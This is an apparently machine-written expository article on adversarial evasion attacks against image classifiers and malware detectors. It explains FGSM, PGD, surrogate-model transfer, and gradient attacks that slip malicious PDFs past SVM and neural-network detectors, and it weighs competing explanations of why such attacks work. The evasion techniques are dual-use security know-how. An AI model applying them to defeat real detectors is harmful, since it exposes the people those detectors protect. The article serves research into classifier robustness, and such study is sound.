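# Adversarial attacks on classical image classifiers, and why they transfer to and from neural networks

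## Classical image classifiers and what it means to attack them

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is a small, deliberate change to a picture that makes the classifier give it the wrong label. In an early example, Biggio, Corona and colleagues altered the grey levels of a handwritten 3 step by step until a support vector machine labelled it a 7, though it hardly looked like one (*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, 2017, first published in 2013). *AdversariaLib* (2016) describes a software library that can rerun the attack, and explains that the label changes as soon as the support vector machine's score for "3" is no longer positive.

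The altered picture is an adversarial example, and the attack is an evasion attack, meaning that the attacker changes an input after training has finished and leaves the training data alone. Most public discussion of such attacks concerns neural networks, but the attacks also work on classical classifiers, which here means any image classifier that is not a neural network. A picture altered to mislead one classifier often misleads another that works quite differently, and researchers still disagree about why.

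### The images and the classifiers

For a classifier, an image is a list of numbers. Much of this research uses two image sets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, describes 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. Half come from US Census Bureau employees and half from high-school students, and no writer contributed to both the training and test images. Each image is grey and has 28 × 28 pixels, which makes 784 numbers. Researchers usually rescale these to run from 0 to 1 (full ink). Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images of animals and vehicles in ten classes, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. MNIST is the easier of the two, which is partly why it dominates comparisons between kinds of classifier. Papernot,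 McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, chose it because every method they wanted to compare does at least reasonably well on it.

Most classifiers turn the list into a continuous score, called the decision function, and then pick a label by comparing the score with a threshold or by taking the class with the highest score. An attacker would most like to know the input gradient, which describes how fast and in which direction the score changes as each pixel changes.

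Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine (SVM) have the same decision function. Each pixel has a fixed weight, and the score is the weighted sum plus a constant:

g(x) = w·x + b

A positive score means one class and a negative score the other. With ten digits there is one list of weights per digit, and the highest score wins. Logistic regression also converts the score into a probability with the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Its training picks the weights that make the correct training labels as probable as possible, while an SVM picks the flat boundary that leaves the widest gap, called the margin, between itself and the nearest training images. Real data rarely allow a clean gap, so SVM training minimises ½‖w‖² + C Σξᵢ, where ξᵢ is the amount by which training image i intrudes on the margin and C sets the penalty for intrusion (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014,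 *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*). For both methods the input gradient is w, which is the same at every image, so a direction that lowers the score of one 3 lowers the score of every 3.

An SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel has a curved boundary. It compares the new image x with training images xᵢ through the kernel k(x, xᵢ) = exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), which equals 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as they grow apart; γ sets how quickly. The decision function is

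g(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + b

where yᵢ is the training label, +1 or −1, and αᵢ is a weight that training determines. That weight is zero for every training image lying safely beyond the margin, so only the images on or inside the margin contribute. Far from all of those, every term in the sum vanishes, the score settles at b, and the input gradient is close to zero.

The k-nearest-neighbours method trains only by storing the labelled images. To label a new image, it finds the k stored images closest to it, usually by straight-line distance, and returns the most common label among them. The vote counts are whole numbers that stay fixed under tiny changes to the image, then jump when a stored image with a different label replaces one of the nearest k. An attacker who computes the gradient of the votes therefore gets zero, except at the jumps, where the gradient is undefined.

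A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no tests, typically on one pixel at a time (is pixel 300 above 0.5?), that leads to a leaf holding the label. *Decision Trees*, in the scikit-learn manual, describes a tree as a piecewise constant approximation, a function made of flat steps. A random forest trains many trees with some randomness in each, for instance by restricting every split to a random subset of the pixels, and combines their outputs. In the original design each tree has one vote, whereas scikit-learn averages the trees' probabilities. Boosted trees are trained in sequence, and their score is a sum of small trees, F(x) = Σ hₘ(x). Each new tree is fitted to the error that the earlier ones leave, as scikit-learn's *Ensembles* explains, and the sigmoid turns the sum into a probability. This method is usually called gradient boosting, after the gradient of the training loss with respect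 to the score. The score itself still moves in steps as the pixels change, so boosted trees, like a single tree, have no useful input gradient.

A neural network stacks weighted sums with a nonlinear function between them. The one that Biggio and colleagues attacked in their 2013 work has a single hidden layer:

g(x) = σ(Σ wₖ hₖ(x) + b), where hₖ(x) = σ(vₖ·x + bₖ)

Each hidden unit hₖ is, in effect, a small logistic regression, and the output is another logistic regression that takes the hidden units as its inputs. Deeper networks repeat this pattern. Convolutional networks, which were the standard kind for images for many years, apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. The chain rule of calculus gives the exact input gradient with little computation, however many layers there are.

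The SVMs, logistic regression and neural networks have usable input gradients, while trees and nearest neighbours do not. Papernot and colleagues list the SVM as non-differentiable, but that is misleading for the purpose of attacking it. Its score has a gradient with either kernel, which Biggio and colleagues write out.

These methods are closer in accuracy on unaltered digits than their reputations suggest. The table gives their error rates on the MNIST test images, without preprocessing, from the list that LeCun and colleagues keep. Different people obtained these results in different years, so small differences mean little.

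| Classifier | Test error |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 12.0% |
| k nearest neighbours, straight-line distance | 5.0% or 3.09%, in two separate experiments |
| Neural network, one hidden layer of 800 units | 1.6% |
| Boosted trees | 1.53% |
| SVM with RBF kernel | 1.4% |
| Convolutional network (LeNet-5) | 0.95% |

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered images. All of these classifiers except the linear one have a clean accuracy of at least 95%, so a high error rate under attack does not mean that they failed to learn the digits.

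Some systems give the classifier hand-designed features instead of raw pixels. These features are measurements that an engineer defined in advance. HOG (histogram of oriented gradients) records how strongly edges run in each direction within each small cell of the image. SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform) finds distinctive points and describes the edge directions around each one in a way that changes little when the image is resized or rotated.

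### How large a change, and who is making it

An attacker who could change an image without limit could replace it with an image of another class, so an attack is only interesting if the change is limited. The largest change allowed is called the perturbation budget, written ε. Three norms are commonly used to measure the size of a change. If δ is the list of changes to the pixels, the ℓ1 norm is the sum of their absolute values, the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value. For example, if an attacker darkens one pixel of a 784-pixel image by 0.3, lightens another by 0.4 and leaves the rest alone, the change has size 0.7 in ℓ1, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 0.4 in ℓ∞.

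The measured size of a change depends heavily on the norm. Moving all 784 pixels by 0.1 measures 78.4 in ℓ1 and 2.8 in ℓ2, far more than the two-pixel change, but only 0.1 in ℓ∞, which is less. An ℓ∞ budget allows a faint change to every pixel, while an ℓ1 budget favours strong changes to a few. Results under different norms or on different image sets cannot be compared directly. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) let every MNIST pixel move by 0.25, arguing that people can still read the digits because nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or no ink. For a photograph they used 0.007, which on their network's scale is about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

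Attacks also differ in what they optimise. Some maximise the classifier's error within a fixed ε, so their results are naturally reported as an error rate. Others look for the smallest change that flips the label, so their results are reported as a distance. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) describes one of each: an iterative method that keeps every pixel within ε of its original value, and DeepFool, which searches for the smallest ℓ2 change by repeatedly treating the classifier's curved boundary as flat. Both are approximate, so when one fails, the classifier may be robust or the attack may be poor. An exact attack removes this ambiguity for a given image because it provably finds the smallest change that alters the label, but it usually takes much more computation.

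Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its trained weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that knowledge and may, for instance, only be able to submit images and read the labels returned. Papernot and colleagues attack commercial services in this setting. Biggio and colleagues describe an intermediate "limited knowledge" case, in which the attacker knows the type of classifier and how it represents its inputs but has neither the trained model nor its training data.

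An attacker without full knowledge of a classifier, called the target, can train a classifier of their own, called the surrogate. (Some papers call them the victim and the substitute.) The surrogate needs training data from the same kind of source as the target's. Biggio and colleagues advise labelling this data with the target's own answers where the attacker can get them, so that the surrogate also copies the target's mistakes. The attacker then uses their full knowledge of the surrogate to compute adversarial examples and submits them to the target.

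Transfer is the success of such examples against the target. Papernot and colleagues define it as the number of images that the target labels differently once the attacker adds the perturbation. But in their experiments they report the share of altered images that the target gets wrong, including any it would have got wrong without the perturbation. The two figures nearly agree when the target is accurate, but the reported share overstates the attack's effect when the target is weak.

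### Two standard attacks

White-box attacks on classifiers with gradients mostly descend from one idea, which is to change the image in the direction that hurts the classifier most. Let L(x, y) be the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output for image x moves away from the true label y. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

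x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and sign replaces each of its entries by +1 or −1 (or 0 where the entry is zero). If the gradient at three pixels is 0.8, −0.1 and 0.02, and ε is 0.1, FGSM changes those pixels by +0.1, −0.1 and +0.1. FGSM ignores the sizes of the entries because an ℓ∞ budget limits each pixel separately, so changing an unimportant pixel by the full ε doesn't reduce how much the others can change. For logistic regression with two classes, this step is the most damaging change the budget allows. For a curved decision function, it is a guess, because it uses the slope at the starting image to predict how the loss changes farther away.

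Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single guess with many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + η · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

The step size η is smaller than ε. If a step takes the image outside the budget, the projection Π brings it back. For ℓ∞, this means clipping every pixel to within ε of its original value. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) presents the ℓ∞ version as a simple extension of FGSM, but the 2013 attack on the handwritten 3 had already alternated gradient steps with a projection, using an ℓ1 budget and the SVM's score in place of a loss.

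PGD can get stuck because the loss may have many separate peaks within the budget. To see how much this matters, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at different peaks of nearly the same height, with no outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better than PGD. This is reasonable for the neural networks they tested, but it doesn't help with a decision tree or a nearest-neighbour rule, where PGD has no gradient to follow and never leaves its starting point.

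### Four explanations and four questions

Researchers have proposed four broad explanations of why these attacks work, and the next four sections take them in this order.

1. Training does little to fix a classifier's score in regions that contain no training images, and attacks push images into those regions.
2. When a score is close to a weighted sum of the pixels, hundreds of tiny changes can add up to one large change in the score.
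3. The cause lies in the data, so different algorithms that learn the same task from the same images end up with much the same weakness.
4. The weakness belongs to particular designs of classifier, and other designs can avoid it.

These explanations can be partly true together, but they lead to different expectations on four questions. The first is whether trees and nearest neighbours are hard to attack, or only hard to attack with gradients. If other methods break them just as easily, a nearly linear score cannot be the whole cause. The second is whether attacks on one kind of classifier work on another. They should if the cause is in the data, and they should mostly fail if each design has its own weakness. The third is whether hand-designed features block attacks. They might if the vulnerability comes from what a classifier learns from raw pixels. The fourth is which classifiers resist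 best when each faces an attack suited to it and has been trained to resist attacks. If design is what matters, some kinds should stay clearly ahead even then.

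## View one: classifiers are unreliable where they saw no data

The first explanation comes from computer security, mainly from Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli's group at the University of Cagliari in Italy. Training evaluates a classifier only on its training images, so the classifier's output in a region of image space that contains none of them has no effect on the training loss. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) call inputs from such regions "blind-spot" points, and explain that training can give a region with few training images any label while barely raising the loss. That label is a by-product of the classifier's scoring formula, and an attacker can search for places where it is wrong.

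Nearly all of the space of possible images contains no training data. Even if every pixel of a 28 × 28 image had to be black or white, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, possible images, and MNIST has only 60,000 for training. This does little harm in ordinary use, because new digits from similar writers fall close to the old ones. Most machine learning assumes stationarity, meaning that later inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. An attacker deliberately violates this assumption by submitting inputs that no ordinary user would produce.

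### Earlier work on spam and digits

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), some of the first work on attackers who adapt to a classifier, treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The filter used naive Bayes, which scores each word by how much more common it is in spam than in legitimate mail, then adds up the scores. In the simplest version of the game, the spammer knows all the scores and may add up to 20 words to a message, so the best plan is to add the words most typical of legitimate mail first. The test collection held 481 spam messages, along with legitimate mail from a linguistics mailing list. At the setting that caught the most spam, the filter missed 94 of the 481 before the attack and all 481 after it. An advertisement padded with twenty words from linguistics discussions is a strange message, but a filter that only adds up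 word scores can't detect the strange combination. A second filter, built to anticipate the padding, missed only 93, though it had the advantage of knowing the spammer's exact strategy and costs.

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) considered a spammer with no inside knowledge of the filter, who could only send test messages to an account behind it and see which ones it blocked. The paper tested two linear filters, naive Bayes and a form of logistic regression, both trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. Using words from an English dictionary, the spammer had to change a median of 23 words to get past naive Bayes and 10 to get past logistic regression. Finding these changes took a median of 261,000 and 119,000 test messages, respectively. Restricting the search to 1,000 common words cut the test messages to 25,000 and 10,000, but the spammer had to change a few more words. The medians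 make the attack look somewhat more effective than it was, because they leave out the runs in which the search never got started, which were 16% of those against naive Bayes and 28% of those against logistic regression.

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, applied the idea of an adversary to handwritten digits, though they were concerned with features that disappear, such as dead pixels in a camera. A classifier that puts too much weight on a few pixels fails when those pixels go missing. They therefore trained against a simulated adversary that sets to zero the K pixels in each training image that contribute most to the correct answer, and chose the weights that did best against it. With K at 50, the adversary could make a 5 look much like a 3, and a 9 like a 7. The finished classifier lost less accuracy than an ordinary linear SVM as pixels were removed from the test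 images. But Globerson and Roweis removed those pixels at random, so they never attacked a finished classifier.

The technique for attacking a classifier came from research on what classifiers learn. In *Discriminative Direction for Kernel Classifiers*, Golland (2001) wanted to understand what a trained classifier had learned about the differences between two groups of shapes. For any input, she found the direction that moves it towards the other class with as little irrelevant change as possible. Biggio and colleagues name this as the inspiration for their 2013 attack, which follows such a direction until the label changes.

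### The 2013 attack, step by step

The attack assumes two classes. A positive score g(x) means "malicious" (or "3", in the digit experiment) and a negative score means "legitimate" (or "7"). The attacker starts from an input x₀ with a positive score and solves

minimise g(x), subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max

where d is a distance and d_max is the perturbation budget. It would be enough to push the score just below zero, but the defender could undo that by moving the threshold a little. Biggio and colleagues therefore have the attacker push the score as low as the budget allows.

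To go downhill, the attacker needs the gradient of g. For a linear SVM it is the weight list w, whatever the input. For an SVM with an RBF kernel it is

∇g(x) = −2γ Σ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)(x − xᵢ)

Each term points along the line between x and one training example. A downhill step moves x away from the malicious examples and towards the legitimate ones, and nearby examples usually have the most influence. The table shows how fast this influence falls with distance for a single training example with weight 1. It uses γ = 0.1, one of the values in the 2013 experiments. The first row gives the distance at which the gradient is largest.

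| Distance from the training example | Kernel value | Length of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 2.24 | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.082 | 0.082 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.000091 |
| 20 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

At a distance of 20 from every training example, the score is reduced to the constant b. If b is negative, the classifier labels the whole empty region legitimate, and the attacker can evade it by moving far enough in almost any direction. If b is positive, the region is labeled malicious, and an attack that strays into it gets stuck because the score is flat there. Training sets b to fit the examples near the boundary, so the label of the empty region is accidental. This is the clearest case of what the Cagliari group means by an unconstrained score.

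To keep the attack from getting stranded, Biggio and colleagues add a second term to the objective:

F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h)

The sum runs over the attacker's n legitimate examples and estimates how densely legitimate examples are packed around x. The parameter h sets how far each example's influence reaches, and λ sets how much density counts relative to a low score. With λ = 0 the term vanishes. With a large λ, the attack moves towards legitimate examples and ends up imitating them, which is why it is called the mimicry term. The term also provides a slope where g is flat. In one of the experiments the kernel was exp(−d/h) with h = 10, which still equals 0.14 at a distance of 20.

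The term makes the attack's route less direct, so the attack usually needs more changes to reach the same score. In a 2014 chapter on SVMs, Biggio and colleagues add that the term can steer the attack away from blind spots where it would have succeeded, which matters most when the attacker can make only a few changes.

Each step then moves x a fixed distance in a direction that lowers F and applies a projection like the one in PGD. The projection also enforces any other restrictions, such as keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. The attack stops when F no longer decreases noticeably, which happens almost immediately where F is nearly flat.

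### From a 3 to a 7

For the digit experiment, Biggio and colleagues trained a linear SVM on just 100 images of 3s and 7s and gave the attacker full knowledge of the classifier. The attacker could change an image by a total of 5,000 grey levels (its ℓ1 distance from the original). Each pixel can vary by 255 levels, so this is enough to turn about 20 of the 784 pixels from white to black. The attack made these changes in 500 steps of 10 grey levels each.

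Without the density term, the score dropped quickly and the final image barely resembled a 7. With λ = 10, the score fell more slowly and the final image looked like a mixture of a 3 and a 7. The experiment shows that a person and an SVM can classify the same smudged digit differently. Because the alterations are easy to see in both cases, it does not show that an invisible change is enough to fool the SVM.

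Biggio and colleagues call this a toy example, and they report no success rate over many digits. It is also weaker evidence for their explanation than it looks. The weight list of a linear SVM is a weighted sum of its training images, as the 2014 chapter notes. A pixel that is blank in all 100 images therefore gets a weight of exactly zero, and the attack without the density term does not change it. The attack followed a direction set by the training data further than the data went, rather than exploiting weights that a lack of data had left arbitrary. The SVM does extrapolate without evidence here, but it does so linearly, and that linearity could explain the result just as well.

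### Malware in PDF files

The larger experiment in the 2013 work tested PDF malware detectors rather than image classifiers, but unlike the digit experiment, it covered nonlinear classifiers and attackers with limited knowledge. Biggio and colleagues collected 500 malicious and 500 legitimate PDF files and counted how often each of about 100 structural keywords appeared in each file. Adding an object to a PDF is easy, but removing one tends to break the file, so the attacker could only raise the counts. The attacker could add at most d_max keywords, with d_max ranging up to 50. The experimenters set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 0.5% of legitimate files, then measured how much malware got through.

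Adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade the linear SVM, however heavily its training had penalised errors. Because the gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere, the attack kept adding the keyword that counted most towards "legitimate", usually /Linearized, until it reached a cap of 100 copies, and then moved on to the next keyword. Each copy lowers the score, so the file doesn't need to resemble any legitimate file. The SVM with an RBF kernel took more added keywords to evade, but it also missed more malware as the limit on added keywords rose.

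A second attacker had only limited knowledge and trained a surrogate of the same type as the detector on 100 files, a fifth as many as the detector had. The labels for these files came from the detector. The attacks worked only slightly less often than those made with full knowledge. Using the true labels instead worked about as well, because the detectors classified almost all the files correctly.

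The surrogate attacks did well without the density term, which is hard to reconcile with the explanation that led to the experiment. If the score in empty regions is arbitrary, the surrogate's score there should be a poor guide to the target's. Biggio and colleagues argue for the density term on this basis, saying that the surrogate is more reliable in densely populated regions, so attacks that end there should transfer better. But the attacks did worse with the term against the linear SVM, and the 2014 chapter reports no significant improvement against the RBF SVM. A likely reason is that two SVMs of the same type extrapolate in the same way, so they give similar scores even where neither has any data.

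The neural network at first seemed much harder to fool than either SVM because the attack stopped after a few steps for most of the malicious files. The network's output g comes from a sigmoid, so its gradient contains the factor g(1 − g). This factor is 0.25 at the decision boundary, where g is 0.5, but only 0.000045 for a file that the network confidently calls malicious, for example one with a weighted sum of 10 before the sigmoid. The hidden units contribute similar factors. An attacker could remove the outer factor by working on the weighted sum rather than the sigmoid's output. Biggio and colleagues instead added the density term, which gave the attack a gradient to follow. The network then let through far more malware, whether or not the attacker knew its weights. The term also helped a fully informed attacker against an RBF SVM with a large γ, where each support vector's influence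 fades especially fast with distance.

Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov, who both worked on the 2013 attack, had recently thought their own PDF detector was robust because they had tested it with a poor attack. According to Biggio and Roli, the detector used an RBF SVM, and the most aggressive evasion the two could devise succeeded for only 0.025% of malicious files. They suspected that the nonlinear kernel made the detector robust. But their evasion was suited to linear classifiers, and in 2014 they used the new gradient attack to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable.

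### The dispute over priority

Biggio and Roli argue in *Wild Patterns* that many papers are wrong to date the study of adversarial examples from 2014, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues published their discovery that imperceptible changes fool deep networks. They cite the spam research of 2004 and 2005, a 2006 paper by Marco Barreno and colleagues that distinguished attacks on training data from attacks on finished classifiers, and a 2007 workshop on the subject at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Before 2010, defenders of spam filters were already trying to spread the weights more evenly over the words, so that a spammer would have to change more words. By this account, deep network researchers later rediscovered several methods that the security field already had, including surrogate classifiers and attacks that alternate gradient steps with projections.

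The record supports most of this. The 2013 attack has the objective, the gradients, the projection and the surrogate, and it was published before the work on deep networks. But Biggio and Roli overstate the case when they say that the 2013 paper contained the first adversarial examples on MNIST against nonlinear algorithms. Its digit experiment used a linear SVM, and the nonlinear classifiers appear only in the PDF experiment.

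The two groups also found different things. Szegedy and colleagues were trying to interpret what networks had learned, much as Golland had been with kernel classifiers, and they looked for the smallest change that would alter the label. They expected a visible change to the object or its background, but the change they found was almost invisible. The earlier work on spam, PDFs and digits had not prepared people for that. Biggio and Roli acknowledge the surprise but think it put the emphasis in the wrong place, because a real attacker has no reason to stop at the smallest change that works and will use the whole budget of allowed changes to make the error as confident as possible. They recommend plotting accuracy against the size of the budget, since a classifier that does well against tiny changes may do badly against slightly larger ones. This is sound advice for judging security, but the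 success of tiny changes is still harder to explain than the success of larger ones.

### Enclosing the legitimate class

To stop classifiers from labeling empty regions "legitimate", Biggio and colleagues propose adding a training penalty for every region that contains few examples but gets that label. The boundary would then close tightly around the legitimate examples, and an attacker would have to imitate them. This isn't always possible, because a malicious PDF, for example, still has to contain a working exploit. Biggio and colleagues also suggest adding attack examples to the training set.

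Tightening the boundary causes more false alarms, because a new legitimate file also differs from every file in the training set and is more likely to fall outside a tighter boundary. Biggio and colleagues acknowledge this, but in their 2013 work they neither test the remedy nor estimate how many false alarms it would cause.

*Wild Patterns* describes a later test on the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot. A deep network turned each camera image into a list of features, and an SVM sorted these lists into 28 kinds of household object. The Cagliari group and its collaborators compared a linear SVM, an RBF SVM, and an RBF SVM that rejected any input too far from its training examples, which is a form of enclosure. The version with rejection helped against small changes and caused some extra errors on unaltered images, as predicted. It stopped helping against larger changes, even though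 the altered image still looked nothing like the object the system classified it as. In one example, the system classified a bottle of laundry detergent as a cup.

The reason is that, as the changes grew, the network's features for the altered image became indistinguishable from those of real training images of the wrong class. The attack had landed in one of the most densely populated parts of the SVM's feature space, which undermines the simple claim that classifiers fail where they saw no data. Biggio and Roli accept that neither a rejection rule nor a better SVM can fix this, because the fault lies in the features, and they conclude that the network's deeper layers need retraining or redesign. One can still argue that the altered image lies in an empty region of pixel space, where training did not teach the network which features to produce, but a defender cannot detect this by measuring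 distance in feature space.

Missing data also doesn't explain why such a small change is enough to cause an error. It gives us good reason to expect wrong labels somewhere in the vast space between the training images, but not so close to an ordinary photograph that the difference is barely visible.

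## View two: many small changes add up in a nearly linear score

A barely visible change to an image can cause an error if the classifier adds up the effects of that change over hundreds of pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that neural networks are vulnerable for this reason, because they behave too much like a weighted sum. Many researchers at the time suspected instead that the networks were too nonlinear.

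### The arithmetic

An 8-bit image file records each pixel in steps of 1/255 of its range. A sensible classifier should therefore give the same label to two images whose pixels all differ by less than that. A linear classifier cannot guarantee this. If an attacker adds ηᵢ to pixel i, the score changes by the sum of wᵢηᵢ over all the pixels. With a limit of ε per pixel, the attacker does best to move every pixel by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. All the terms then push the same way, and the score moves by

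ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁

Suppose an image has 784 pixels, every weight is +0.02 or −0.02, and the attacker changes each pixel by ε = 0.1. Each change then moves the score by 0.002. If the attacker chooses the signs so that every change moves the score in the same direction, the total is 784 × 0.002 = 1.57. If the signs are random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by only 0.002 × √784 = 0.056. Choosing the signs is therefore √784 = 28 times as effective.

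In one example, a logistic regression gives an image a score of 1.5, or a probability of 82%. Changing every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the score brings it to −0.07 and flips the label. Changes of the same size in random directions typically leave the probability between 81% and 83%. For a 200 × 200 pixel image and weights of the same size, the chosen changes would move the score by 80, while random ones would typically move it by 0.4.

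Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved a similar result for the ℓ2 norm. For random noise to flip a linear classifier's label with a given small probability, it must be larger than the smallest change that flips the label by a factor proportional to √d, where d is the number of pixel values. They trained a linear SVM to tell 4s from 5s, with every image scaled to length 1. The smallest change that flipped the label averaged 0.08, while random noise could reach 0.97 before it flipped more than 1% of the noisy copies. The ratio is about 12, which matches the geometric prediction of √784 / 2.33, where 2.33 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 1% of a normal distribution in the upper tail.

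The same arithmetic explains why training on noisy images helps so little. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with random noise of up to ε in each pixel, and FGSM still fooled it on 86% or 90% of test digits, depending on the kind of noise. With ordinary training, the error rate was 89%. Training on FGSM examples reduced it to 18%.

### From weighted sums to networks

The argument is exact for logistic regression with two classes. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model on MNIST 3s and 7s, and it got 1.6% of the unaltered digits wrong. After FGSM moved each pixel by 0.25, it got 99% wrong.

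For neural networks, the argument also assumes that the score is nearly linear over the distance the attack covers. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that designers aim for this because nearly linear networks are easier to train. The common rectified linear unit (ReLU), for example, passes positive inputs through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. People who use sigmoid units tune them to stay mostly in the nearly linear middle of the curve. FGSM treats the loss as linear, so its success on a network is some evidence that the loss is fairly close to linear.

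The table shows how FGSM affected three classifiers on all ten digits, again with ε = 0.25. Softmax regression is logistic regression for several classes. A maxout network is a neural network in which each unit returns the largest of several weighted sums. The RBF network gives each class a score that is highest at one point and falls in every direction from it, so it is far from linear.

| Classifier | Error under attack | Average confidence in its mistakes |
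|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| RBF network | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The RBF network still got more than half the digits wrong. But its confidence on unaltered digits averaged 60.6%, so a user could have spotted most mistakes by their low confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues call such networks "naturally immune", which is too strong because one FGSM step is a weak test of a sharply curved score. An attack designed to produce confident mistakes might have found some.

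The result also fits the missing-data explanation, because a score that fades away from its centre is both nonlinear and low in regions without training images. This experiment doesn't show which property helped. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested the classifiers on 10,000 images of random noise. Softmax regression assigned some digit more than 50% confidence in 59.8% of them, and the RBF network did so in none. But RBF networks generalise poorly, so they aren't a practical defence. The researchers also tried deeper networks with similar units, and every one that resisted attack had a high error rate on its own training images.

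### Are many pixels enough?

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the score itself grows with the number of pixels, just as the attacker's effect on it does, and only the ratio of the two matters. They enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear SVM on each size. To make the SVM misclassify 99% of the test digits, an attacker needed an ℓ2 change of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one. Spread evenly over the pixels, that is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so having fifty times as many pixels gave the attacker no real advantage.

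They also built a linear classification problem with 10,000-pixel images and no adversarial examples. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM learns to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. To reach the boundary, an attacker has to turn the whole right half grey, which makes the image ambiguous to a person too.

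Tanay and Griffin's third objection is that attacks on linear digit classifiers are easy to see, unlike attacks on deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues thought nobody would recognise that their perturbation was related to 3s and 7s. Tanay and Griffin show that the weights look much like the average 3 minus the average 7, so the attack partly erases one digit and faintly draws the other. In their own explanation, the boundary tilts along directions in which the training images hardly vary, until it lies close to the data.

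These objections show that neither linearity nor a large number of pixels is enough by itself, but they leave the addition argument standing. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, give the exact condition for a linear classifier without a constant term. An attack exists when

ε‖w‖ ≥ |w·x|

where the norm on the left is ‖w‖₁ if the budget is in ℓ∞. The right side is the image's own score, a sum in which the pixels may agree or cancel. In the half-black, half-white problem all the relevant pixels agree, so the attacker has no advantage. Where the pixels mostly cancel, the image's score grows only like √n, while the attacker's sum grows like n. Enlarging a digit repeats the pixels it already has, so the old and new pixels agree and the ratio stays put.

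Vilucchio and colleagues prove that for random Gaussian data, where the pixels do cancel, the probability that an attack exists approaches 1 as the dimension grows, unless the learned weights point in exactly the true direction. This holds for typical dense weights, though not necessarily when most weights are zero. It holds even for attacks that leave the true score unchanged.

Photographs lie somewhere between enlarged digits and random noise. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank three sets of high-resolution pictures to four sizes, from 64 to 400 pixels a side, and trained 192 networks, each on a single size. The attack needed a smaller change per pixel on larger pictures. For one network trained to resist attacks, the mean squared change that sufficed for 90% of the pictures fell from 0.00067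 at the smallest size to 0.00002 at the largest. This doesn't contradict the experiment with enlarged digits, because a larger photograph contains detail that a smaller one lacks. The paper leaves open whether the cause is the geometry of high dimensions or the design of the networks.

### How linear are networks?

Proofs about networks with random, untrained weights support the addition argument. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) shows that for many standard designs the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient starts out proportional to √d. The reason is easiest to see in a single weighted sum, where designers start the weights at about 1/√d to keep the size of the score steady, so the absolute values of the d weights add up to about √d.

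*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that one gradient step usually flips the label of a random convolutional network. The step's length is on the order of the image's length divided by √d, where d is the number of values in the image. For 784 values, that is a constant times 1/28 of the image's length. The proof shows that the score starts out small, that its gradient is not small, and that the gradient barely changes over the distance needed. The score therefore falls steadily until its sign flips, as in the linear argument, but with a guarantee that curvature won't prevent the flip. The proof covers untrained networks with a fixed number of layers and smooth units, and training could change the result.

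*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports evidence from trained networks and concludes that it falsifies the linear argument's basic assumption. A ReLU network divides the space of images into regions and is exactly linear within each. If the linear argument held exactly, an image and its FGSM version should lie in the same region. They did not, and the path between them crossed more regions than a path in a random direction.

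That conclusion goes too far, because the argument requires only a roughly constant slope, and a score can have nearly the same slope across many regions. Goodfellow and colleagues examined the slope more directly, though for only one image. They plotted a maxout network's ten class scores as they moved an image of a 4 along the FGSM direction. The scores followed straight segments, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε.

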